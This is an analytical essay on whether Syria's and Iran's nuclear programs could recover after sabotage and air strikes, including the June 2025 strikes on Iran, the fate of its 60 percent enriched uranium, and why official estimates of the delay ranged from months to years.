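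These stocks were much less useful to Syria than the surviving French fuel was to Iraq, because Syria would still have needed a new reactor and a reprocessing plant to get plutonium from its uranium.

There is no sign that Syria tried to rebuild its nuclear program. After 2007 the remaining research and storage sites were mostly inactive, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations they visited in August 2026, though on 1 September they were still waiting for sample results. Before Assad fell, the lack of evidence meant little, because undeclared material could go uninspected for years. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) discussed some 50 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium metal, and the possibility of its going to Iran, 13 years before anyone got to inspect it. The lack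 of evidence counts for much more now that a cooperative government has opened the sites.

Assad controlled Syria for more than three years between the strike and the start of the civil war in 2011, and apparently did nothing to rebuild. The war, a common explanation for Syria's failure to rebuild, therefore doesn't account for those years. But such a reactor takes more than three years to build, so a slow or hesitant start might have left few traces.

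Foreign dependence explains the early years better. North Korea had helped to build the reactor, and Syria would probably have needed that help again. Iran had a similar problem at Bushehr, where West German builders would not resume work after Iraq's air raids. The reactor did not run until 2011, after Russia had taken over. But Syria did not need foreign help for everything, since it could evidently make its own fuel, even if North Koreans had taught it how.

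Exposure would have made a second attempt riskier, because Israel had already found one reactor and the IAEA was asking questions from 2008. Syria denied having had a reactor, and Grossi thinks it "very possible" that the Syrians set off explosions of their own at the site to hinder an investigation. Building another would have put that denial at risk. Dependence and exposure together probably kept Syria from rebuilding before 2011, and after that the war alone would have been enough to stop it. Fear of another Israeli raid may also have mattered, but no published Syrian record shows what Assad was thinking.

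### Iran in 2020 and 2021

Iran suffered three major acts of sabotage within twelve months. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked the building at Natanz where workers assembled advanced centrifuges. On 11 April 2021 an attack knocked out the main and backup power supplies of the underground enrichment plant there. On 23 June 2021 saboteurs damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel for the Karaj attack.

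The April attack did the most immediate damage to enrichment. When centrifuges lose power, they slow down through speeds at which they vibrate violently, and many can crash. The figures below show how many cascades Iran was feeding with uranium in the main plant. All the counts are the IAEA's. Crisis Group reports the one from before the attack, the May count comes from the agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), and *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021) relays the last.

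| Date in 2021 | IR-1 cascades | IR-2m cascades | IR-4 cascades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 30 | 4 | 1 | 35 |
| 24 May | 15 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| 25 August | 29 | 5 | 2 | 36 |
| 13 November | 28 | 6 | 2 | 36 |

Iran therefore had slightly more cascades working in August than before the attack, and some had better machines, because the IR-2m and IR-4 are more advanced than the IR-1. Production recovered too. Between mid-February and late May the plant averaged about 2.4 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a day, even though the first eight weeks came before the attack. In the autumn it made 4.9 kilograms a day.

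The number of installed centrifuges would not have shown the damage. Ten days after the attack, IAEA inspectors listed 38 cascades as installed and noted only that Iran was using "a number" of them. The Institute for Science and International Security inferred from the May count of cascades in use that the attack had destroyed 15 IR-1 and three IR-2m cascades, which would be about 3,000 centrifuges, or three times the usual estimate for Stuxnet. But some of the idle cascades may only have lacked power. Inspectors could not settle the question because Iran had since February been withholding their recordings of what it took out of storage.

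Iran could replace so many machines quickly because it had thousands of spares. The 2015 nuclear deal had required Iran to take most of its centrifuges out of service, but Iran kept them in monitored storage instead of destroying them. The deal also allowed it to replace broken IR-1s with stored ones. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had enough IR-1s and IR-2ms in stock to replace the ones it lost.

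At Karaj, Iran had reportedly resumed work by late August 2021, two months after the attack. The Arms Control Association relayed reports that Iran had made parts for about 170 centrifuges there by November. In January 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would make rotor tubes and bellows in Esfahan instead, at a site that a European diplomat described as "better protected", according to Rudaw's *Iran stops using nuclear site after attack*. By 4 April, within ten months of the attack, Iran had moved the Karaj machines to Natanz, the IAEA found, and it said it would start them up on 13 April. Some production of parts must have continued or restarted in Karaj, because Israel bombed a centrifuge workshop in the city in June 2025.

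The assembly center took longer to replace. Iran chose to build the new one in a tunnel near the main Natanz complex, and in November 2021 Albright and colleagues still described it as under construction. The 2020 explosion may therefore have had the longest effect of the three, even though it destroyed no working cascade. By then Iran had also not started installing ten of the cascades it had planned for the main plant, including five with advanced machines. A shortage of parts or assembly space could explain that delay, but Iran may have held back for other reasons.

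Meanwhile, Iran was installing advanced centrifuges elsewhere. By 9 November 2021 it had a cascade of 166 IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow, its smaller and better-protected plant, and had begun to fill another. It had started enriching uranium to 60 percent at the Natanz pilot plant on 17 April, six days after the power attack. Its stock of this uranium grew from 2.4 kilograms in late May to 17.7 kilograms in early November. Albright and colleagues thought that about 40 kilograms, enriched further, would be enough for one weapon.

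The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in June 2021 that Iran's breakout time was at least 2.3 months, compared with 1.75 months without the April attack, a difference of about two and a half weeks. By November the minimum had fallen to three weeks, because Iran had built up its stocks of uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent at plants that the attack had not stopped.

### Sabotage or the end of the deal?

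Critics of sabotage often cite Iran's jump to 60 percent enrichment as proof that sabotage backfired. Defenders reply that Iran was already breaking the limits of the 2015 deal, which the United States had abandoned in May 2018. The dates support each side on different points.

Iran was expanding its program well before the first explosion. It exceeded the deal's limit on its stock of enriched uranium on 1 July 2019, a year before the assembly center blew up, and exceeded the 3.67 percent enrichment limit a week later. In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any limits on its nuclear operations. Iran was also using advanced centrifuges before the April 2021 attack. In March it had begun feeding uranium into its third and fourth cascades of IR-2m centrifuges and its first cascade of IR-4s. Its plan for six more IR-1 cascades at Natanz was dated 9 April, two days before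 the attack, though the IAEA received it the day after the attack.

Iran began enriching to 20 percent on 4 January 2021, under a law that parliament had passed a month earlier. The causes are harder to separate here, because the law was a response to American sanctions but passed days after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's best-known nuclear weapons scientist. The killing probably helped it pass. The same law ended much of the IAEA's extra access to Iran's program on 23 February, also before the April attack.

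There is much stronger evidence that sabotage prompted Iran's move to 60 percent enrichment. Iran's notice of the plan to the IAEA was dated 13 April, two days after the power failure, and President Hassan Rouhani presented the move as an answer to the attack. Talks on restoring the deal had opened in Vienna on 6 April, so Iran also had a reason to want something new to bargain with, but the talks alone would not explain why it acted that week.

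Iran already had the ability to make 60 percent uranium before the attack. Its engineers used two cascades of IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges that were already running at the pilot plant, and fed them uranium already enriched to 5 percent. The deal barred Iran from accumulating any enriched uranium from those machines. Most likely, the deal's collapse put Iran on a path toward higher enrichment, and the sabotage brought the 60 percent step forward by months or perhaps years. The attack did the saboteurs serious harm if Iran would otherwise have stayed at 20 percent while negotiators talked, but little harm if Iran would have taken the step later in 2021 anyway. By June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent.

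The sabotage more clearly caused Iran to move its workshops to safer places. It also left inspectors unable to monitor the Karaj plant, which made centrifuge rotors, for about six months. The attack there destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras and badly damaged another. Iran then removed all four and did not let the agency install new ones until December. Albright and colleagues warned that some of the plant's output could have gone to a secret site during that time.

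### Who could start again

Iraq's nuclear program recovered after the 1981 attack on Osirak but not after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein ruled the country and wanted nuclear weapons both times, and in 1991 he had far more trained people, working designs for centrifuges and bomb parts, and equipment hidden from inspectors. Skill and ambition weren't enough to rebuild the program after 1991 because foreigners could now enter the factories, remove the fuel and restrict what Iraq bought.

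| Attack | Means of starting again | Outside control afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | staff and money, but no replacement reactor | inspectors saw only declared material | larger secret program by another route |
| Iraq, 1991 | staff, designs and hidden equipment | searches, dismantlement and sanctions | no new weapons program |
| Syria, 2007 | fuel and graphite, but probably no builder | little access, but close scrutiny | no known rebuilding |
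| Iran, 2009–10 | homemade centrifuges and spare capacity | regular inspections and sanctions | centrifuges replaced within months |
| Iran, 2021 | thousands of stored centrifuges and its own workshops | reduced inspections and sanctions | working cascades restored within five months |

A program can survive the loss of its foreign supplier. Iraq could not replace Osirak and Syria could not replace al-Kibar, but Iraq had oil money, several hundred nuclear specialists and a leader prepared to spend ten years on a different method. Syria seems to have had less money, fewer specialists and a less committed leader. A program can also recover under inspections that only count declared material. Iraq built its secret program during such inspections, and Iran repaired Natanz in full view of the inspectors.

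Iran had the easiest recovery because the saboteurs broke things that it already made or kept in stock. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps expected that Iran could also rebuild bombed facilities fairly quickly because it had its own experts. The events of 2021 support this only in part, because the halls were still standing then and Iran only had to install new centrifuges in them.

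## What did the June 2025 strikes on Iran destroy, and what survived?

By the ceasefire of 24 June 2025, Israel and the United States had damaged or destroyed nearly every known Iranian plant for enriching uranium, converting it or making centrifuges. As far as outsiders can tell, they had not destroyed Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and they don't seem to have tried. Iran had already done about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed to bring that stock to weapons grade. It probably kept some centrifuges too, but it lost the equipment it had built for turning enriched uranium into the metal needed for a bomb.

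### Twelve days

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran told the agency it planned a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked on 13 June, and its opening strikes hit the enrichment site at Natanz and killed nine nuclear scientists. Over the following week it bombed the Isfahan nuclear complex twice and also hit several centrifuge workshops, an unfinished reactor near Arak, and offices and laboratories that it linked to weapons research.

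Israel had no bomb that could reach Fordow, the enrichment plant Iran had built inside a mountain, but the United States did. On 22 June, seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs, twelve on Fordow and two on Natanz, while a submarine fired about two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. Cancian and Park of CSIS nevertheless credit Israel's longer campaign with most of the damage.

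IAEA inspectors last visited the three enrichment plants between 27 May and 11 June. Iran has not let them return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Nearly everything outsiders know about the damage therefore comes from satellite images, old building plans and statements by the governments involved. These sources are good evidence about buildings above ground but much weaker evidence about the underground halls and tunnels, where Iran kept most of what mattered.

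### The enrichment plants

Before the war, Iran had 125 cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges at its three declared enrichment plants, according to the IAEA. Most were in the underground halls at Natanz and enriched uranium to no more than 5 percent. *Iran Update, June 27, 2025* (Moore, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Fordow, though far smaller, made nearly 90 percent of the uranium enriched to 60 percent. A pilot plant at Natanz made the rest of the 60 percent material.

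Israel destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant and the electricity supply for the whole Natanz site. The power loss alone could have wrecked many of the spinning centrifuges in the halls, as probably happened there in April 2021, but bombs probably reached them too. *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* (Albright and Faragasso) identified two or three small craters above the halls in images from 14 June and a larger hole after the American raid. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso) later overlaid the new images on one taken during the halls' construction, which indicated that the American bombs had likely gone straight into a hall full of centrifuges.

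The twelve bombs dropped on Fordow left six holes. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* concludes that the bombers put two bombs into each hole and aimed at ventilation shafts leading down into the plant. The images don't show whether any bomb broke into the centrifuge hall. Grossi said on 23 June that nobody could yet assess the damage underground, but that he expected it to be very significant because centrifuges are so sensitive to vibration (World Nuclear News, *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*). Three days later he said the machines at Fordow were "no longer working".

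Grossi based his inference on the size of the bombs and the fragility of the centrifuges. The inference is strong, and Moore and colleagues made it too, judging that the raid had likely destroyed all 13 cascades that were enriching uranium at Fordow. It is weaker for centrifuges that were not spinning, because a stationary rotor can survive a shock or a power cut that would make a spinning one crash.

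Replacing these plants would be much harder than the repairs of 2021, when Iran had intact halls, thousands of stored centrifuges and working factories. This time it would need to restore electricity, ventilation and cooling before installing anything, at sites that its enemies had just shown they could hit. It would also need to make or find the centrifuges, and Israel had also attacked the workshops.

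### Conversion and metal at Isfahan

The Uranium Conversion Facility at Isfahan turned processed ore into gas for the centrifuges. Other buildings on the site were for turning uranium into metal, which can serve as reactor fuel or as the core of a bomb.

Israel and the United States hit more than two dozen buildings there, by CSIS's count. Israel's first raid destroyed the building that housed the production line for enriched uranium metal, and damaged a fuel plant and a chemical laboratory. On the night of 20 June, Israel hit another metal plant, an unopened one meant for natural and depleted uranium. American missiles then severely damaged the conversion facility. All of these buildings were above ground, so images show the damage clearly. The IAEA also lists the metal production area as damaged.

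Albright and colleagues expect the conversion facility to be hard to rebuild because it relied on a lot of imported equipment that is now under sanctions. Its loss hinders any plan to fuel power reactors or build up a new stock of uranium from ore, but hardly delays a first bomb made from the uranium gas Iran already has.

Israel also bombed the heavy-water reactor near Arak on 19 June, breaching its dome, and damaged the heavy-water plant next door. Albright and Faragasso count the reactor as the loss of a possible future source of plutonium. But it was years from starting, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, and Iran had been building it to a modified design that would make far less plutonium than the original.

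### The centrifuge workshops

In Karaj, the city near Tehran where saboteurs had damaged a workshop in 2021, Israel destroyed the two main buildings in which Iran made centrifuge parts. It also hit a building in Tehran where Iran made and tested rotors for advanced centrifuges, and a workshop at Isfahan that had taken over some of the work from Karaj. It destroyed Kalaye Electric, a centrifuge research site in eastern Tehran, in an attack that Israel never announced and that Albright's group first reported in September after studying the images.

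The evidence varies by workshop. Images from 17 June show rubble at Karaj. Albright and Faragasso could not locate the workshops in Tehran and Isfahan, and thought the Isfahan one might be inside the tunnels north of the complex. Inspectors had not been able to check centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021, so Iran could have had other workshops that escaped the bombing because nobody abroad knew about them.

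Iran still knows how to build centrifuges, as Grossi has pointed out, but it needs precision machinery and special materials, many of which it has to smuggle in. It managed to get them after Stuxnet, but that took years, and its main factories were still standing.

### Weapons research and the scientists

Israel also attacked sites that it said Iran would use to design and build the weapon itself. Most belonged to a military research organization known by its Persian initials, SPND. Albright and colleagues describe it as a successor to the Amad Plan, the organized nuclear weapons program that Iran shut down in 2003.

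| Site | Reported role | Damage in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan 2, Tehran | SPND's first headquarters, with a physics institute | several buildings destroyed |
| newer SPND headquarters, Tehran | management and offices | still standing, but probably gutted |
| Sanjarian | explosives testing under the Amad Plan | several buildings destroyed |
| Shahid Meysami, near Karaj | explosives and special materials | several buildings destroyed or damaged |

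The strikes clearly damaged these sites, but it is unclear how that affected weapons work. Inspectors had never visited Lavisan 2, Sanjarian or the newer headquarters, so there is no independent record of what was in them in June 2025, and much of the case that they mattered comes from Israel. Albright and Faragasso also noticed several trucks outside the newer headquarters the day after an attack, which suggested to them that people were removing documents and equipment.

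Such sites are easier to replace than an enrichment plant. Iran Watch notes that a team could make a weapon's non-nuclear parts at laboratory scale. Iran had developed several of those parts before 2004. Before the strikes, estimates of how long weaponization would take ranged from a few months to two years, so it is hard to measure how much delay the strikes added.

The scientists killed in the strikes may be harder to replace than the buildings. An Israeli ambassador said the strikes had killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists, including the nine who died on the first day. Some had worked in the weapons program before 2003. The dead included Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, a former head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, who had survived an assassination attempt in 2010.

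CSIS argues that these deaths could do as much harm as the loss of facilities. Running centrifuges, handling uranium hexafluoride and assembling a weapon all depend on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people gain over years and can't fully write down. In Iraq, by contrast, nearly all the scientists survived the bombings of 1981 and 1991 and could go back to work.

Still, 14 people are a small part of a program that ran more than 20,000 centrifuges. Their deaths probably matter most in weapon design, where a few people may hold most of the experience, and least in enrichment, which Iran had done at scale for 18 years. Albright and Faragasso, who think the strikes did enormous damage overall, say only that the killings disrupted weapons work "in the short term".

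### Where was the uranium?

The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms for Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium is reliable. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and the agency estimated the remaining 8 kilograms from how the plants had been running.

The location of Iran's enriched uranium was much less certain. Before the war, Iran kept it at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and the IAEA published the amounts but not where they were stored. According to The Jerusalem Post, the agency first reported in February 2026 that some of the uranium enriched to 60 percent had been in the tunnels at Isfahan.

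The United States did not try to destroy those tunnels. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that they were too deep even for the 30,000-pound bombs, so the missiles hit the entrances. Senator Lindsey Graham said after a briefing that the highly enriched uranium "wasn't part of the targets". Iran had filled the entrances with soil by 20 June, which could have protected whatever was inside. Diplomats later told reporters that the tunnels seemed largely unharmed. Albright and colleagues are less sure, because they don't know which warheads the missiles carried, and some types could have done severe damage inside.

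Iran may also have moved some of the uranium. On 13 June its foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, and Grossi later said that these had probably included moving highly enriched uranium. The containers are small and easy to transport. The best-known evidence is a satellite image of trucks lined up at Fordow before the American raid, but the trucks could have been either taking valuables out or bringing them in because Iran thought Fordow was safe. In November 2025 the IAEA still believed that the uranium had not left the three sites.

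### Spare centrifuges and untouched tunnels

Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges survived. Iran Watch counted about 3,900 advanced machines that were installed but not running in May 2025, and some of these may be salvageable. Probably fewer than 3,900 still work, since a direct hit destroys idle machines too.

Iran may also have had centrifuges that it never installed. After inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops in 2021, they saw new machines only after they reached a plant, and the Arms Control Association says Iran was known to make them faster than it installed them. Iran Watch calculated that if Iran had made 10 percent more advanced machines than it installed over the next four years, it would have had more than 1,300 spares, but the 10 percent is a guess. In September 2026 The Jerusalem Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the strikes had eliminated the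 vast majority of Iran's centrifuges but that a "sizable number" had survived deep underground.

The attackers did not strike Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex just south of Natanz that may be deeper than Fordow. Iran chose the site for its centrifuge assembly center after the explosion of July 2020. Iran has said that the center will be able to assemble several thousand advanced centrifuges a year, and Albright's group thinks the halls are also big enough for an enrichment plant. The complex was still under construction in June 2025 and had no known production, but it gave Iran a protected place to rebuild. An older pair of tunnels nearby also escaped attack. A truck left that area on 18 June, and Albright and colleagues suspect that Iran may have used the tunnels to store enriched uranium from Natanz.

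Even less is known about the plant that Iran declared on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but cancelled when the bombing started. Diplomats and Albright's group believe it was inside the Isfahan tunnels, close to the uranium. Iran wrote in its letter only that it "intends to establish" the plant, which could have been an empty hall or nearly ready. In February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that the plant had also been attacked, but gave no details. In November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters.

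### Why the stock matters more than the halls

The separative work needed to enrich uranium depends on the starting uranium, the product and the waste. Centrifuges never extract all the uranium-235, and the waste is typically still 0.3 to 0.4 percent uranium-235, according to the Washington Institute.

Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculated that Iran had put about 55,330 units of enrichment work into its 60 percent uranium and would need only another 564 to enrich all of it to 90 percent. The standard formula gives the same results if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 during enrichment to 60 percent and 20 percent in the final step. On those assumptions, Iran had done 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent enrichment.

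The share of enrichment work already done barely depends on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. If the final step's waste also contains 0.3 percent, the remaining work rises to about 1,330 units and the share already done falls to about 98 percent. Iran Watch's estimates imply 97 percent, partly because they assume that uranium enriched to "up to" 60 percent averages only 54. The assumption about waste also affects how many bombs the stock could supply. Goldston gets nine, because some uranium-235 stays behind in the rich waste. Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* gives ten, using the IAEA's planning figure.

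The same formula shows how the enrichment work was spread across Iran's whole stock of enriched gas on 13 June. All these figures assume that the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235.

| Enriched to at most | Uranium | Work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2,391 kg | about 4,100 units |
| 5 percent | 6,024 kg | about 43,400 units |
| 20 percent | 184 kg | about 7,100 units |
| 60 percent | 441 kg | about 55,300 units |

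Uranium enriched to 60 percent made up less than 5 percent of Iran's stockpile by weight, but producing it took half of the enrichment work that went into the stockpile. Iran can hide the containers that hold this uranium, but it cannot move the halls where the uranium was enriched.

Goldston estimates that one cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges, less than 1 percent of the machines Iran had installed before the war, does 912 units of enrichment work a year. That cascade would need about 61 years to produce Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium, but only about seven and a half months to enrich that stock to weapons grade, producing enough for one weapon every 25 days. An attack that destroyed 99 percent of the centrifuges could therefore still leave Iran able to enrich its existing stock to weapons grade.

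A secret site with 1,044 centrifuges would take up about as much floor space as two and a half basketball courts. Iran Watch estimates that, once running, it could enrich enough of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium for five weapons in about a month and a half. Iran would first have to dig out the uranium, fit out a hall and get the centrifuges running, which could easily take longer than the enrichment.

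The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) declined to estimate a breakout time. In September 2025 it wrote that, for the first time in over 15 years, Iran had "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium in its centrifuge plants. Any estimate would have rested on guesses about how many centrifuges had survived and whether Iran could reach its uranium. This is a good reason not to treat 25 days as a forecast. If Iran had no working centrifuges left, it could not enrich its 60 percent uranium any further, however little work remained to reach weapons grade.

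Destroying the enrichment halls apparently stopped Iran from adding to its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium. Iran had added 32 kilograms between 17 May and 13 June. At that pace, by the IAEA's planning figure, it would have gained enough material for another bomb about every five weeks, or ten in a year. The strikes reduced the number of weapons Iran could build much more than they delayed a first one. Aaj News' *US intelligence*, a May 2026 report on American assessments, suggested that slowing Iran significantly might require removing or destroying the stock itself.

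### Is metal now the tighter limit?

Lyman (2025) argues in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment* that Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium is already usable in a weapon, and that the public debate has largely overlooked this. CSIS agrees that such a bomb is possible but thinks Iran is unlikely to build one, because it would be inefficient and too big for a missile.

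Iran could build such a bomb without more centrifuges, but it would still have to turn the gas into metal. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, therefore pointed to the destruction at Isfahan as a main sign of success, saying Iran could not build a bomb "without a conversion facility". Albright and Faragasso also call the loss a bottleneck. They expect Iran would have to build a new metal line in secret, which would be risky and could take a long time.

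The Arms Control Association thinks Rubio overstated the effect. Iran had recently designed and built such a line, had made small amounts of metal in a laboratory at Isfahan, and might already own the equipment to do so again. Once a facility exists, the work takes only one to three weeks by the IAEA's planning figures.

Iran's record gives some support to each side. In August 2021 it told the IAEA that it had made 200 grams of uranium metal enriched to 20 percent, so its chemists know the process. But Iran Watch assumes that the core of one weapon takes 16 kilograms of metal, 80 times as much. Albright and Faragasso say Iran had tested the Isfahan line with 20 percent uranium, while the Arms Control Association says Iran never operated the line. If it never did, Israel destroyed an unproven plant, and Iran would have had problems to solve in making enough metal for a weapon even without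 the attack.

The Jerusalem Post's sources thought in September 2026 that the main task in containing Iran might be shifting from stopping enrichment to stopping metal production and other weapons work. That makes sense if Iran has a few hundred working centrifuges and can reach its uranium, because it could then produce weapons-grade gas within weeks, while the metal and other parts would take longer. If the uranium is still under rubble or no cascade survived, Iran could have metal production ready and still lack the weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

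## Why did estimates of Iran's delay range from months to years?

Within ten days of the American raid of 22 June 2025, officials had estimated Iran's delay at anywhere from a few months to "many years". Much of the gap arose because some officials meant the time to rebuild enrichment plants and others meant the time to build a bomb. US intelligence estimates that became public in May 2026 imply that the strikes delayed a first weapon by about six months, close to the lowest of the early figures.

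### The first ten days

The lowest estimate leaked first. On 24 June CNN reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, thought the strikes had probably set Iran's program back by only months. Washington Examiner's *US strikes only set Iranian nuclear program back by months, intelligence suggests* puts the delay at less than six months. The five-page DIA report was preliminary, and the agency had low confidence in its finding, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. In US intelligence work, low confidence means the information behind a judgment is thin or may be wrong. The agency's doubt was about its own estimate, though The Washington Times (2026) mistakenly wrote that it was about the White House's claims.

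The Trump administration responded the next day. The CIA's *Statement from Director John Ratcliffe about Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) cited new intelligence that several key facilities "would have to be rebuilt over the course of years". Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, also said that rebuilding Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan would likely take years.

Israel's Atomic Energy Commission went further on the same day. It assessed that the American and Israeli strikes together had set back Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons "by many years", and that the setback could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material (Israeli Prime Minister's Office, *Statement by the Prime Minister's Office*, 2025).

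On 2 July the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the strikes had degraded Iran's program by one to two years, "probably closer to two years". He offered no evidence, as The Algemeiner's *Iranian Nuclear Program Degraded by Up to Two Years, Pentagon Says* (2025) notes. Reporters disagreed about what the figure measured. Al-Monitor (2025) took it as a setback to enrichment. Flaherty and Luna (2025), in *Iran's nuclear program knocked back 'closer to 2 years,' Pentagon says*, took it as the time until Iran could build a weapon, and contrasted it with the estimate of months given by the IAEA's Rafael Grossi. But Grossi's estimate was only for getting a few cascades running again.

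The table also includes two later estimates. These give the total time Iran would need for a bomb, not the delay.

| Date | Source | Estimate | Stated confidence | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | leaked DIA report | months, reportedly under six | low | unclear ("the program") |
| 25 June 2025 | CIA director | years | none given, but "credible" intelligence | rebuilding key plants |
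| 25 June 2025 | Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | "many years" | none given | ability to develop weapons |
| late June 2025 | head of the IAEA | months | none given | restarting a few cascades |
| 2 July 2025 | Pentagon | one to two years | none given | enrichment or a weapon |
| summer 2025, public in May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | nine months to a year in total | none reported | a weapon |
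| August 2026 | James Acton | under a year in total | tentative | a bomb |

Just Security pointed out early on that the CIA and DIA findings might both be right. If the DIA was estimating how soon Iran could build a bomb, Iran could recover that ability within months even while its large plants lay in ruins for years. The DIA's estimate is harder to reconcile with the Israeli commission's, which explicitly referred to weapons.

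### About six months

The clearest estimate became public in May 2026, almost a year after the strikes, in a Reuters story that Arab News ran as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). According to its anonymous sources, US agencies had thought before June 2025 that Iran could probably make enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in about three to six months. After the strikes, they lengthened this to about nine months to a year.

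The difference is probably six months. The agencies were probably unsure about the same things before and after, such as how fast Iranian engineers could finish the other parts of a weapon. If so, the low figures (three and nine months) should be compared with each other, and so should the high ones (six and twelve). Both comparisons give six months. The difference could be as little as three months (from six to nine) or as much as nine (from three to twelve), but these extremes compare the top of one range with the bottom of the other.

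Rebuilding the enrichment plants would take far longer. Nephew notes that Iran spent most of twenty years building its program, and Ratcliffe and Gabbard both expected the main sites to take years to rebuild. The agencies could accept that and still expect a bomb within a year of an order to build one, because Iran would not need those sites for a first bomb if it could use its stock of enriched uranium.

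Even careful readers can confuse the delay to Iran's program with the total time Iran would need to build a weapon. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026) compares the Pentagon's two years with the one year in the Reuters story and calls the first figure double the second, although the Pentagon's figure is a delay and the Reuters figure is a total. If the Pentagon's one to two years did refer to a weapon, the disagreement is bigger than it looks, because adding that delay to the earlier estimate of three to six months gives a total of 15 to 30 months, compared with the agencies' 9 to 12.

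Reuters also reported that the estimate had not changed after two months of renewed war in 2026. The United States had mostly attacked Iran's conventional forces, leaders and arms industry. Israel hit some nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March, but some analysts thought the June 2025 strikes had left few major nuclear targets that were easy and safe to destroy.

The unchanged estimate suggests, but doesn't prove, that the new attacks achieved nothing. Iran could have shortened the timeline in the eight months between the two campaigns, and the second campaign could have undone that progress. Gabbard's written testimony to the Senate in March 2026 makes this less likely. She wrote that Iran's enrichment program had been "obliterated" and that there had been no effort to rebuild it since June (Hall and Schneid, 2026). In person, though, she told the senators that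 Iran had been "trying to recover" and still intended to rebuild (Al-Monitor, 2026).

### Can Iran reach its uranium?

Two analysts who agree on the damage to the bombed buildings can still reach very different estimates of the delay if they disagree about Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* calculated Iran's breakout time with and without that stock.

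CSIS estimated that Iran could break out in roughly one to three months if it can reach all its uranium. Iran would take about six weeks to install nine cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, then five to ten days to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. If Iran has lost its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, it has to start from material enriched to 5 percent or less, and CSIS estimated that breakout would take six to twelve months or longer. That estimate looks too short even on CSIS's own assumptions. CSIS allowed six months to a year to restore enrichment capacity, 10 to 12 weeks to set up the cascades and one or two months to enrich the uranium. These steps would take about 9 to 17 months if Iran did them one after another.

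Both calculations also assume that Iran has thousands of undeclared centrifuges. Without the enriched stock, Iran would need 15 to 20 cascades, or roughly 2,600 to 3,400 machines at about 170 per cascade. CSIS guessed that Iran's damaged industry could make 75 to 100 a month. If Iran had to build them all, it would need two to four years just to make the machines.

The number of hidden centrifuges matters much less if Iran still has its stock of enriched uranium. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports an Arms Control Association estimate that about 100 advanced centrifuges could produce enough material for one weapon within weeks. Robert Goldston's figures for the IR-6 centrifuge give about six weeks for that many. An estimate of several years is reasonable for someone who thinks the uranium is out of reach and Iran has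 few spare centrifuges, but not for someone who thinks Iran can dig up its uranium.

Israeli officials believed that Iran had not moved the uranium and that it lay buried under Isfahan and Fordow, according to CSIS. That may explain much of their confidence. But US intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening. David Albright's institute estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms may be there, enough for about six weapons by the IAEA's planning figure. The IAEA believed Isfahan held about half the stock, which would still be enough for five. Iran could therefore still have a faster route to a first bomb even if it lost everything at Fordow and Natanz.

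### Material or know-how?

Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear program, was not surprised that the estimates stayed the same in 2026. He told Reuters that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, and that the material was probably buried too deep for American bombs to reach. On this view, more strikes on buildings would hardly change the timeline while the uranium survives.

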